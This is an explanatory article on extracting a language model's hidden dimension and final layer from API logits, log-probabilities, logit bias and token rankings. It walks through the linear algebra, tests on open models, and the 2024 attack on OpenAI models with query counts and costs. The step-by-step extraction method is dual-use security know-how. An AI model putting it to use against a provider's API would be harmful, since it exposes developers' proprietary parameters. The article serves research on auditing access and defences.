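# Model stealing through logits and log-probabilities, and what it means for giving auditors grey-box access

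## What are log-probabilities, and what is grey-box access to a model?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Before the model outputs a token, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Most users see only the text. Someone who also sees the scores can tell how close the other tokens came to being chosen, and can measure properties of the model that can't be measured from sampled text alone. This makes the scores useful to auditors, who are outside people or organisations that evaluate a model under an agreement with its developer.

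These scores can also reveal details of a model that its developer keeps secret, as two research groups working at the same time showed in 2024, using scores that commercial models returned to paying customers. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the internal width of a third. Both are examples of model stealing, or model extraction, which means using a model's answers to queries to recover its parameters or architecture, or to build a working imitation of it. A developer who gives an auditor the scores therefore also reveals something about the model, and how much depends on what kind of scores the auditor gets and how many.

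### One prediction, from prompt to log-probabilities

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of four tokens, "Paris", "Lyon", "a" and "seven", and receives the prompt "The capital of France is". The body of the network (in current models usually a transformer) condenses the prompt into a short list of numbers called the hidden vector. In this example, the hidden vector has two entries, 2 and 1. The number of entries is the model's hidden dimension, or width, written h, so here h = 2.

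The last layer turns the hidden vector into one raw score per token, called a logit. The layer is a table of weights, the output projection matrix W, with a row for each token and a column for each entry of the hidden vector. Here it has four rows and two columns. If the row for "Paris" is (1.5, 1), multiplying it entry by entry with the hidden vector (2, 1) and adding the results gives a logit of 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 4. Rows of (0.5, 1) for "Lyon", (1, −1) for "a" and (−0.5, 0) for "seven" give logits of 2, 1 and −1.

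Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. A function named softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and then divides each value by the sum of them all:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i and p_i its probability. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of p_i, which is also the definition in Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, a guide for users of its Gemini models. It is 0 for a token the model is certain of and negative for everything else.

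| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 54.598 | 0.8390 | −0.176 |
| Lyon | 2 | 7.389 | 0.1135 | −2.176 |
| a | 1 | 2.718 | 0.0418 | −3.176 |
| seven | −1 | 0.368 | 0.0057 | −5.176 |

The third column adds up to 65.073, whose natural logarithm is 4.176. Subtracting 4.176 from any logit in the table gives that token's log-probability. In general, a token's log-probability at a given position in the text is its logit minus a constant that all tokens share.

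Adding 10 to every logit makes them 14, 12, 11 and 9. Each exponential grows by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,026. Their sum grows by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the last two columns of the table do not change. An observer who has only the log-probabilities cannot tell whether the logits were 4, 2, 1 and −1 or 14, 12, 11 and 9.

Log-probabilities preserve the difference between any two logits. For example, the gap between "Paris" and "Lyon" is 2 in both. Finlayson and colleagues use this property by applying the centred log-ratio, a standard transformation that subtracts the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary from each log-probability. In the toy example it gives 2.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5, the same values as subtracting the average logit from each original logit. A complete set of log-probabilities is therefore nearly as useful as the logits for working out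 a model's internals.

Real models run the same steps with bigger numbers. Carlini and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, Meta's family of openly released models, with hidden dimensions from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens; GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000. The vocabulary size, v, is usually far larger than the hidden dimension, h, so tens of thousands of scores come from a few thousand numbers. This imbalance lets an outsider infer the model's width and last layer.

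### Four ways to hand over the scores

A developer can return only sampled text. In the toy example, the user then sees "Paris" about 84 times in 100 and has to estimate the probabilities of other answers by counting how often each one appears.

The developer can instead return the log-probabilities of tokens that the user names. Someone who asks about "Lyon" and "seven" gets −2.176 and −5.176. This is often all an evaluator needs for a multiple-choice test, because only the tokens for the answer letters matter.

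Top-k log-probabilities cover only the k most likely tokens. With k set to 2, the user gets log-probabilities for "Paris" and "Lyon". The user knows only that the other two tokens share the remaining probability, a little under 5%. In a real vocabulary, tens of thousands of tokens would share that remainder.

The full output vector holds the logit or log-probability of every token in the vocabulary at one position.

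vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, has settings for all of these. By default it returns no scores. A user can ask for the k most likely tokens, for up to 128 named tokens, or for the whole vocabulary, and the token that the model actually sampled comes along in each case. The same program can score the tokens of the prompt as well as those of the answer. Raw logits are a separate option in NVIDIA's software for serving models, which, according to NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs*, leaves them off unless the user switches them on. So handing over any of the four forms is a matter of configuration, at least for whoever runs the model.

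Commercial APIs, the interfaces customers use to query a hosted model, give narrower access. LangChain, a library for building applications on top of language models, lets users of Google's models request between 1 and 20 top candidates per step, according to its documentation. OpenAI's Java library also provided log-probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens in 2025, according to its reference page *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API returned complete logit vectors. Finlayson and colleagues suspect the main reason is that a full vector is large and expensive to send, with 100,000 numbers for every token of text if the vocabulary has that size. They add that providers may also want to prevent abuse, because full outputs help in training copies of a model.

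The four forms are less separate than they look, because some APIs also offer a logit bias, which lets the user add a chosen number to the logits of chosen tokens. It is ordinarily used for tasks such as blocking unwanted words. In the toy example, adding 6 to the logit of "seven" raises it from −1 to 5, which puts it at the top of the list, 1 above "Paris". The user can then subtract the 6 to find that "seven" was originally 5 below "Paris". Repeating this for every token recovers full output vectors from a top-k API, though it takes many queries. An agreement that limits an auditor to the top few log-probabilities but doesn't cover logit bias may therefore allow more access than its drafters think.

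### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The usual terms for what an auditor may see come from software testing and security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies them to AI. With black-box access, the auditor can design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings. The paper's examples are input embeddings (the vectors into which the network first converts its input), the activations of inner neurons, and sampling probabilities. White-box access is full access to the system. The auditor can see its weights, activations and gradients (which show how a small change to a weight or an input would change the result), and can fine-tune the model (train it further).

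Log-probabilities are the logarithms of sampling probabilities, so they fall in the grey-box tier, near the black-box end. In Casper and colleagues' overview of auditing techniques, the only technique that grey-box access adds to black-box access is searching for prompts that make the model misbehave, using changes in the probabilities to tell whether the search is getting closer. They stress that grey-box access covers a wide range. At the end nearest white-box access they place "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy its parameters. A further category, outside-the-box access, covers documentation, training data, source code and other context, and is unrelated to scores.

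Definitions of grey-box access vary. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also puts log-probabilities and logits under grey-box access. But its grey-box tier includes fine-tuning on custom data, which Casper and colleagues reserve for tiers closer to white-box access, and it lists logits again under white-box access, for evaluators who can alter them as well as see them. A developer who says auditors had "grey-box access" could mean the five most likely tokens at each step or nearly unrestricted access to the model, so the term needs to come with a list of what the auditors could see and do.

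More confusingly, Carlini and colleagues call the models they attacked black boxes, even though their attack reads log-probabilities and uses the logit bias. They follow an older convention among security researchers, who call a model a white box if users can download it and a black box if users can only send it queries, whatever the answers contain. An auditor would now call the same access grey-box, and OpenAI's ordinary customers had it when Carlini and colleagues ran their experiments.

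### What a thief may want, and what a developer may lose

Most research on model stealing came after *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), in which Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied simple models hosted by Amazon and the machine-learning service BigML, using the confidence values returned with each prediction. With only the predicted labels, they could still build copies that matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

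*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between a copy's accuracy and its fidelity. Accuracy means the copy performs as well as the original on some task, while fidelity means it gives the same outputs, including the mistakes. If a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, a copy that also gets 95 right but misses five different questions is equally accurate, yet it agrees with the original on only 90. Someone who wants to avoid paying for the original needs only accuracy, but someone who wants to rehearse an attack on it needs fidelity, because the copy must have the same weaknesses.

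Jagielski and colleagues measure fidelity over a chosen set of inputs and call agreement on every possible input "functionally equivalent" extraction. Carlini and colleagues use "fidelity" in this stricter sense, which is the one that matters for attacks on logits. A functionally equivalent copy need not have the original's weights. In many networks, doubling the weights leading into a neuron and halving those leading out of it changes no output, so no amount of querying can tell the two versions apart.

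Model stealing can target a model's training settings, architecture, learned parameters or approximate behaviour, according to *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than 100 papers on attacks and defences. If a language model's scores are exposed, its developer risks three losses.

The smallest loss is an architectural fact, the model's hidden dimension, or width. OpenAI and Google both declined to publish the size of the models that Carlini and colleagues studied. Width often correlates with total parameter count, so a competitor who learns it can better guess the model's total size. The next loss is one layer of weights, the matrix W, which has eight numbers in the toy example and many more in practice, though it is still a small part of the whole model. The loss with the most obvious commercial importance is a working copy of the model.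 A competitor would make one by distillation, training a student model to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, which requires no knowledge of the teacher's internals.

These losses need separate evidence. An attacker can recover the width or the last layer almost exactly by solving equations, but this covers only a fragment of the model. Distillation aims for accuracy across a whole task and works to some degree from text alone, so the evidence needs to show how much the scores improve it, which can't be inferred from a successful theft of the last layer.

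Researchers disagree about how seriously to take this leak. Carlini and colleagues find it surprising that anyone can steal any parameters of a production model, and worry that extensions of their attack might recover more. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the attack. Finlayson and colleagues found much the same leak but would rather keep it. They argue that it lets customers detect when a provider has quietly changed a model, and that knowing the width does not help a competitor improve its own model. Charnock and colleagues list the exposure of hidden dimensions as a risk of giving evaluators grey-box access, but think that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably contain it. The two attack papers are about API customers, and an auditor who has signed a contract and whose queries the developer can log is in a different position.

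## How do logits reveal a model's width and its last layer?

A language model has far more logits than entries in its hidden vector, so the logits cannot vary independently. An outsider who collects enough output vectors can work out how the logits depend on each other, and from this recover the hidden dimension h and the output projection matrix W, apart from an ambiguity in W that no query can resolve. The method needs only linear algebra, and it works on any model whose last layer is a linear map from the hidden vector to a larger vector of logits.

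### Why the logits depend on each other

A toy model shows the effect. It has four tokens, A, B, C and D (v = 4), and its hidden vectors have two entries (h = 2). The table gives the rows of W and the logits for three prompts, with each prompt's hidden vector at the top.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1: (1, 2) | Prompt 2: (3, 1) | Prompt 3: (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
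| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| D | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 1 |

For every token, the logit for prompt 3 is the sum of the logits for prompts 1 and 2, because the hidden vector (4, 3) is the sum of (1, 2) and (3, 1) and multiplication by W preserves sums. An outsider can't see W or the hidden vectors, but can tell from the logits alone that those for prompt 3 can be computed from the other two sets.

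The same is true of any further prompt. Every possible pair of numbers is some combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1), so the output for any pair is the same combination of the outputs for prompts 1 and 2. If a new prompt gives A a logit of 5 and B a logit of 1, then C must have 6 and D must have 4. The model's outputs therefore all lie on a two-dimensional plane inside the four-dimensional space of possible logits.

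For a model of any size, the logits for a prompt are

z = W · x

where x is the hidden vector of length h and z is the output vector of length v. The product is a combination of the h columns of W, with the entries of x as the weights. So all of the model's output vectors lie in an h-dimensional subspace of the v-dimensional space. Finlayson and colleagues call this subspace the model's image, and the restriction itself has been known since 2018 as the softmax bottleneck.

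### Counting the dimensions

To find h, the outsider has to count how many of the collected output vectors are independent of each other. The algorithm of Carlini and colleagues has five steps:

1. Choose a number n that is larger than any plausible value of h.
2. Send the model n random prompts and record the output vector for each.
3. Write the vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Q.
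4. Compute the singular values of Q and sort them from largest to smallest.
5. Find the place where the ratio between one singular value and the next is largest. The number of values before that drop is the estimate of h.

Singular values come from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds perpendicular directions in which a set of vectors spreads out. Each singular value measures the spread in one direction, and it is zero if no vector has a component in that direction. The toy table has singular values of about 10.68, 2.43 and 0, so its outputs spread in two directions and h = 2.

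With exact arithmetic, counting the singular values above zero would reveal the model's width. But production models round their numbers, sometimes to only 16 or 8 bits, which turns the zeros into small positive values. The algorithm therefore looks for the sharpest drop in the values. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with Pythia-1.4B, an openly released research model with a hidden dimension of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, all the singular values are substantial and an attacker can't tell how wide the model is, but beyond 2,048 prompts the number of substantial values stops growing.

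The attacker doesn't need to know h in advance, as long as they collect more than h vectors. Finlayson and colleagues found that about 1,000 extra vectors were plenty. They tested the method with single-token prompts on Pythia models with hidden dimensions from 512 to 1,024, and the singular values dropped exactly at the true dimension each time.

The count is correct only if the columns of W are linearly independent and the hidden vectors span all h dimensions. Otherwise it is too low. Carlini and colleagues consider an undercount very unlikely, since thousands of hidden vectors from random prompts would all need to have no component in some direction.

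These numbers are small for anyone who receives full output vectors, because a model computes a new vector for each token it generates. Generating an answer of about 5,000 tokens would probably produce enough vectors to measure a hidden dimension of 4,096, provided that the hidden vectors span all 4,096 dimensions. An auditor who stores full vectors during ordinary testing would therefore have the data for this measurement without sending unusual prompts.

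### Why part of the vocabulary is enough

The outsider can also leave out most of the vocabulary. Without the row for D, the toy table's outputs become (1, 2, 3), (3, 1, 4) and (4, 3, 7). The third is still the sum of the first two, so the number of independent outputs is still two.

If the table loses the row for C as well, only (1, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 3) remain. Vectors with two entries span at most two dimensions, so the count would be two whether the model's hidden dimension was 2 or 200. The outsider therefore needs logits for more than h tokens. Any set of that size will work unless the rows of W for those tokens happen to span fewer than h dimensions, which is unlikely. The outsider must use the same set for every prompt, because each row of Q must belong to one token.

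Measuring the width takes far fewer logits than recovering the whole last layer. For a model with a hidden dimension h of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, an attacker measuring only the width can ignore roughly 95% of each output vector. To recover the last layer's matrix W, the attacker needs every token's logit from at least h output vectors, because each token has its own row in W.

### What changes with log-probabilities

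Most interfaces return log-probabilities instead of logits. The constant that separates the two differs from prompt to prompt, and the outsider doesn't know it. In the toy model it is 3.42 for prompt 1, 4.44 for prompt 2 and 7.07 for prompt 3, which gives these log-probabilities:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Sum of 1 and 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.42 | −1.44 | −3.86 | −3.07 |
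| B | −1.42 | −3.44 | −4.86 | −4.07 |
| C | −0.42 | −0.44 | −0.86 | −0.07 |
| D | −4.42 | −2.44 | −6.86 | −6.07 |

The sum now differs from the output for prompt 3 by the same 0.79 for every token. The unknown constants have added one direction to the data, in which the values for all tokens rise or fall by the same amount. An outsider who ran the algorithm on these numbers would therefore count three dimensions instead of two.

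Centring the log-probabilities, as Finlayson and colleagues do, removes the extra direction. For prompt 1 it gives −0.25, 0.75, 1.75 and −2.25, and for prompt 2 it gives 0.5, −1.5, 1.5 and −0.5. Adding the two lists entry by entry gives 0.25, −0.75, 3.25 and −2.75, which are the centred values for prompt 3, so the count is two again.

Centring over the whole vocabulary requires a log-probability for every token. Someone who has log-probabilities for only some tokens can subtract one token's log-probability from the others, which also cancels the constant. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, prove that these differences, for any fixed set of h tokens, are a linear transformation of the hidden vector. They wanted to reconstruct hidden prompts from a model's outputs, and this result let them compress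 each output to about h numbers without losing information. In practice they used 100 more tokens than h, chosen at random. They suspect that some tokens' rows in W are so similar to combinations of other rows that they add almost no information.

An attacker who has log-probabilities instead of logits can recover the rows of W only relative to each other. If a developer added the same numbers, say (5, 5), to every row of the toy W, all four logits for a prompt would shift by the same amount and no log-probability would change. The missing information doesn't affect the probabilities that a copy of the layer produces.

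### From the subspace to the last layer

The collected outputs also reveal the last layer, W, up to a change of internal coordinates. In the toy model, an attacker can write the outputs for prompts 1 and 2 as the columns of a matrix, whose rows are then (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (−1, 2). These aren't the rows of W, but the matrix can replace W. Multiplying it by (1, 0) gives the output for prompt 1, by (0, 1) the output for prompt 2, and by (1, 1) the output for prompt 3.

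Carlini and colleagues do this with the SVD, which uses all n outputs at once and so reduces the effect of rounding. The SVD splits the data into three matrices:

Q = U · Σ · Vᵀ

U contains the perpendicular directions, Σ contains the singular values, and Vᵀ contains the proportions in which each output combines the directions. The attacker keeps the h largest singular values and multiplies U by Σ. The result is

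U · Σ = W · G

where G is an h-by-h matrix that the attacker doesn't know. In the toy example, where the attacker used two outputs directly, the columns of G are the hidden vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1).

An attacker can't determine G from logits alone. G and G⁻¹ cancel, so a network with the matrix W · G and hidden vectors G⁻¹ · x computes the same logits as the original. For the smallest LLaMA model, W has about 131 million entries (32,000 × 4,096) and G has about 16.8 million (4,096 × 4,096), so the number of unknowns left after the attack is about 13% of the number of entries in the layer.

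An earlier attack avoided this ambiguity by assuming that the attacker knows more. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021), in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*, extracted the last layer of text classifiers, which sort texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Each classifier consisted of a private last layer on top of an encoder, a network that turns a text into a hidden vector. They assumed that the attacker has a copy of the encoder, which is realistic when a company builds its classifier on a published model such as Google's BERT. The attacker can then compute the hidden vector for every query and solve the equation directly for W, the only remaining unknown.

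With an unmodified encoder, the copied classifiers agreed with the originals on 100% of inputs. This took between one and two queries per entry of the hidden vector, for example 1,536 queries for an encoder with a width of 768. The attack worked less well if the owner had trained the encoder further, because the attacker's hidden vectors were only approximations. On a test of positive and negative reviews, agreement was 10% lower than with the best attack based on training a copy, although the algebraic attack used 1,821 queries instead of 67,349.

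The classifiers had only two or three outputs, far fewer than the entries of their hidden vectors, so their outputs did not lie in a smaller subspace and no one could have read the width from them. Carlini and colleagues say that their recovery of the layer closely resembles the 2021 method, but they could do without the encoder because language models have many more outputs than hidden entries. Without the encoder, they had to leave the matrix G unknown.

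### Tests on open models

Carlini and colleagues ran both parts of the attack on six models from the GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA families. These models are open, so anyone can compare the recovered values with the real ones.

| Model | True hidden dimension | Recovered hidden dimension | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 0.00003 |
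| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 0.00005 |

The recovered dimension was exact or off by one for five of the six models. The largest model needed more queries than the smaller ones but was otherwise no harder.

The error in W is the root mean square difference between the entries of the true matrix and the recovered one. Before computing it, Carlini and colleagues chose the h-by-h matrix that brought the recovered layer closest to the true one. An attacker couldn't do this, because it requires the true W. The figures therefore show that the attack recovers everything about the layer except G. Choosing this matrix can't explain the close fit by itself, since for LLaMA 7B it provides only 4,096 adjustable numbers to match each column of 32,000 entries.

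For comparison, a randomly initialised matrix has an error of 0.02. Carlini and colleagues describe this as 100 to 500 times the error of their reconstruction, but in the table the ratio ranges from about 33 for GPT-2 XL to about 670 for Pythia-1.4B.

GPT-2 Small is the exception, with a recovered dimension 11 below the true one. Carlini and colleagues examined the model's final hidden vectors for 10,000 queries and found that the vectors, which have 768 entries, spanned only 757 directions. When they ran the model with more precise arithmetic, all 768 directions appeared, though about a dozen had far smaller singular values than the rest. At normal precision, rounding errors hide those directions. So the attack had correctly measured the number of dimensions the model uses in practice, which usually matches the number in its specification.

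Khilar (2026), an independent researcher, reproduced the effect in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* by confining a toy model's hidden vectors to fewer dimensions than they had entries. Khilar also added random noise to the model's logits and found that the width is much harder to hide than the layer. The model's hidden dimension was 64, and the count was still correct even when the noise was as large as the typical logit. The error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise, from 0.000003 at the lowest noise level to 0.036 at the highest.

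Developers often store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Carlini and colleagues recovered the same hidden dimension from LLaMA 7B with the same number of queries at 16, 8 and 4 bits, even though the coarser rounding could have acted like noise.

### What normalisation adds

Almost all current language models rescale the hidden vector just before the last layer. The two common methods are RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, and LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the entries and then does the same division. Both give all hidden vectors nearly the same length, so the vectors lie practically on a sphere. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned weight, which an attacker can treat as part of W. Some models also add a learned constant, called a bias, to each entry.

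A matrix can stretch and turn a sphere, but it can't bend it, so the result is always an ellipse or its equivalent in more dimensions. In the toy model, suppose normalisation gives every hidden vector (a, b) a squared length of 5, so that a² + b² = 5. The logit of A is a and the logit of C is a + b. If x stands for the logit of A and y for the logit of C, every output satisfies

2x² − 2xy + y² = 5

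which is the equation of an ellipse. The hidden vector (1, 2) gives the point (1, 3), the vector (2, 1) gives (2, 3), and both are on it.

The ellipse helps the attacker rule out most candidates for G. A wrong candidate usually implies hidden vectors of different lengths, which normalisation doesn't allow. In the toy model, doubling the first entry of each hidden vector and halving the first column of W would leave the logits unchanged, but the hidden vectors would no longer lie on a circle. By fitting an ellipse to the outputs, the attacker can find a transformation that puts them back on a circle.

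Rotations are still possible, because they don't change any lengths. Suppose we rotate every hidden vector in the toy model by a quarter turn, so that (1, 2) becomes (−2, 1). If we rotate the rows of W the same way, they become (0, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and the logits are still 1, 2, 3 and −1.

More queries can't reveal the rotation, because a rotated model has different weights but gives the same logits for every possible prompt. A developer could make one by rotating what each layer adds to the hidden vector and adjusting the weights applied to the vector to undo the rotation. Carlini and colleagues prove that this works for all common transformer designs. It also works with reflections. LayerNorm slightly narrows the set of possible rotations because it treats one direction differently from the rest. For a hidden dimension of 4,096, a rotation has about 8.4 million free numbers,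 half as many as G.

Logits can also reveal whether a model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the average of each hidden vector, which removes one dimension, but the bias that models add afterwards hides this. Carlini and colleagues cancelled the bias by subtracting the average output vector from every output. The number of dimensions they measured then fell by one for GPT-2 and Pythia, which use LayerNorm, and stayed the same for LLaMA, which uses RMSNorm. It also stayed the same for Gopher-7B, a Google DeepMind model that might have been misclassified because it combines RMSNorm with biases.

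### The cost of finding the ellipse

Carlini and colleagues described how to fit the ellipse and tried it on Pythia-14M, a very small model, but considered it too expensive for large production models. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) worked out the cost in detail in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. They want to use the ellipse to identify which model produced an output, which is reliable only if outsiders can't reconstruct it and forge outputs that lie on it.

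An ellipse in h dimensions has h(h + 3)/2 unknowns, and each output vector supplies one equation. If the hidden dimension h is 4,096, an attacker needs 8,394,752 output vectors, compared with about 4,096 to find the subspace. An attacker who uses a commercial API needs many calls for each vector, so the total number of queries grows slightly faster than the cube of the hidden dimension.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the cost at OpenAI's September 2025 prices would be about $1,000 for babbage-002, OpenAI's smallest available text model, and over $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The cost would be over $16 million for a model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 70B and prices like those of GPT-4 Turbo.

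These prices are a poor guide to the costs for an auditor who gets full output vectors, because the auditor doesn't have to piece each vector together from many calls. A model computes 8.4 million vectors while writing 8,400 answers of 1,000 tokens each, and a large evaluation could produce that much text.

Computation is a much bigger obstacle for both. The attacker has to solve a system with millions of equations and as many unknowns. With known methods, the time grows with the sixth power of the hidden dimension, so doubling the dimension multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues timed the calculation on 64 processors for dimensions from 8 to 256 and extrapolated to larger models. They estimate that a typical model with 70 billion parameters would take thousands of years, but warn that the figure is only meant to give an intuition. The extrapolation is long, since going from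 256 to 8,192 increases the time about a billionfold. Memory is also a problem, because the system for a hidden dimension of 4,096 has about 70 trillion coefficients, which would fill over 500 terabytes at the usual eight bytes each.

On a small model with one million parameters and a hidden dimension of 64, the method accurately recovered the ellipse's shape, position and orientation but slightly underestimated its size. The underestimate comes from a small constant that normalisation adds to avoid division by zero, which leaves the hidden vectors just inside the sphere.

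The lack of a fast algorithm protects large models, but there is no proof that one can't exist. Finlayson and colleagues tried graphics processors, which ran out of memory, and approximate methods, which were too inaccurate. They leave open whether someone could produce new points on the ellipse without fitting all of it. For now, an attacker can expect to recover a large model's last layer up to the matrix G, and can narrow this down to a rotation only if the model is small.

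### Rankings without any scores

A developer who hides the numbers and returns only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely, would still reveal information about W. In the toy model, the logit of A is always halfway between those of C and D, so A always ranks between them. Four tokens can be ordered in 24 ways, but this leaves only 8 that can occur without ties. Someone who collects enough rankings can work backwards from them to learn about W.

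In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) recovered an approximate last layer from open models using only rankings of the full vocabulary. This overturned the common assumption that this kind of attack needs log-probabilities. The approximation is too coarse to reproduce the exact set of rankings the model can produce, and they prove that finding a matrix that fits a given set of rankings is computationally intractable in general.

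The attack fails if the interface ranks too few of the top tokens. But an auditor who receives a complete ranking of the vocabulary may learn roughly what the last layer contains, even if the developer has never disclosed any probabilities.

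## What happened when the attack was tried on commercial models?

The tests on open models assumed that the attacker receives full output vectors, which commercial APIs did not provide. Carlini et al. and Finlayson et al. therefore assembled each vector from many partial API responses. In early 2024, finding the hidden dimension of an OpenAI model this way cost between $1 and $800. OpenAI and Google have since blocked the cheapest method, and some of their newest models return no scores.

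### How logit bias brought hidden tokens into view

In December 2023, OpenAI's customers could request log-probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens at each position, according to OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023). The vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, so more than 99.99% of the scores stayed hidden. The five visible tokens also changed from prompt to prompt, but the attack needs scores for the same tokens every time.

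The logit bias setting solved both problems for an attacker. Customers could add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens, and the API calculated the log-probabilities after adding it, so an attacker could push any token into the top five.

The first toy model, with logits of 4 for "Paris", 2 for "Lyon", 1 for "a" and −1 for "seven", shows how this works. Suppose its API returns only the top two log-probabilities, which leaves out "seven". If the attacker adds a bias of 10 to the logit of "seven", that logit rises to 9, and the API returns −0.008 for "seven" and −5.008 for "Paris". Subtracting 10 from −0.008 doesn't recover the original log-probability of "seven", because the bias has also changed the constant that separates logits from log-probabilities, from 4.176 to 9.008.

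"Paris" provides a way around this. Its own logit hasn't changed, and its log-probability contains the same new constant, which cancels when the attacker subtracts one log-probability from the other. If R is the unbiased reference token, i the hidden token, B the bias and y the returned log-probabilities, then

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

In the example this gives −5.008 + 0.008 + 10 = 5, which is the true gap between the logits of "Paris" and "seven". (Carlini and colleagues' paper has −B in this formula, but that contradicts their own definition of y and would give −15 here. The version in Finlayson and colleagues' paper agrees with +B.)

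When each answer includes five scores, the attacker uses one for the reference token and learns four new ones, so a full vector for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 queries. Recovering the last layer of a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 takes about 102 million queries. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that these would cost $512 at rates like those of gpt-3.5-turbo. The cost is low because each query can use very few tokens.

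Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries further by choosing biases that made the model repeat one token, so that a single query returned scores for several positions. Until 2023, OpenAI's API also offered a simpler way to get many scores at once. It returned log-probabilities for the tokens of the prompt as well as the answer, which would have given an attacker scores at every position of a long prompt, but OpenAI had already removed this option.

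### What an attacker can do with fewer scores

Carlini and colleagues also developed attacks on APIs that return only one log-probability, or none. They measured how closely the recovered logits matched the true ones, in bits of precision. Each extra bit halves the error, and 23 bits correspond to about seven decimal digits.

| What the API returns | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
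|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 log-probabilities | Four new tokens and a reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top-5 log-probabilities | Five new tokens, no reference token | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top-1 log-probability | Small change in the top token's score | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| No log-probabilities | Search for one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| No log-probabilities | Search for many tokens at once | 18.0 | 3.7 |

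All of these attacks need logit bias. Using all five scores for new tokens was slower and less precise in practice than using four, though it should have been faster. Finlayson and colleagues had the same problem. Large biases give the chosen tokens almost all of the probability, and rounding then obscures the tiny remainder the attacker needs to calculate the original values.

The top-1 attack works even if customers can only lower a token's logit by 1. In the toy model, lowering "Lyon" by 1 raises the probability of "Paris" from 83.9% to 90.4%, which can only happen if "Lyon" started at 11.35%. For a token with a one-in-a-million probability, the change would be far smaller and could be lost to rounding, so this method is the least precise of the five.

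If the API returns only text, the attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs it. "Seven" overtakes "Paris" at a bias of 5, which again reveals the gap between their logits. Testing many tokens in the same query makes this search much more efficient. The best version needs about 15 times as many queries per logit as the top-5 attack, and its results are precise enough to be useful. Withholding log-probabilities while still allowing logit bias therefore makes the attack more expensive but doesn't stop it.

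### Results on five OpenAI models

Carlini and colleagues tried the top-5 attack on five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024. They had advance permission to attack only these production models.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of recovering the matrix W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
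| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right. This confirmation is the strongest evidence that the method works on production models, although readers can't check the two withheld dimensions.

The evidence for recovering the matrix is narrower, because the notes to the results show that Carlini and colleagues carried out the full attack only on ada and babbage, although they write in one sentence of the paper that it worked on all five models. They did not run it on the other three, to protect the weights, and estimated the cost from each model's size. After alignment with the true matrix, the errors in the recovered matrix were 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, about the same as for the open GPT-2 models after the same alignment.

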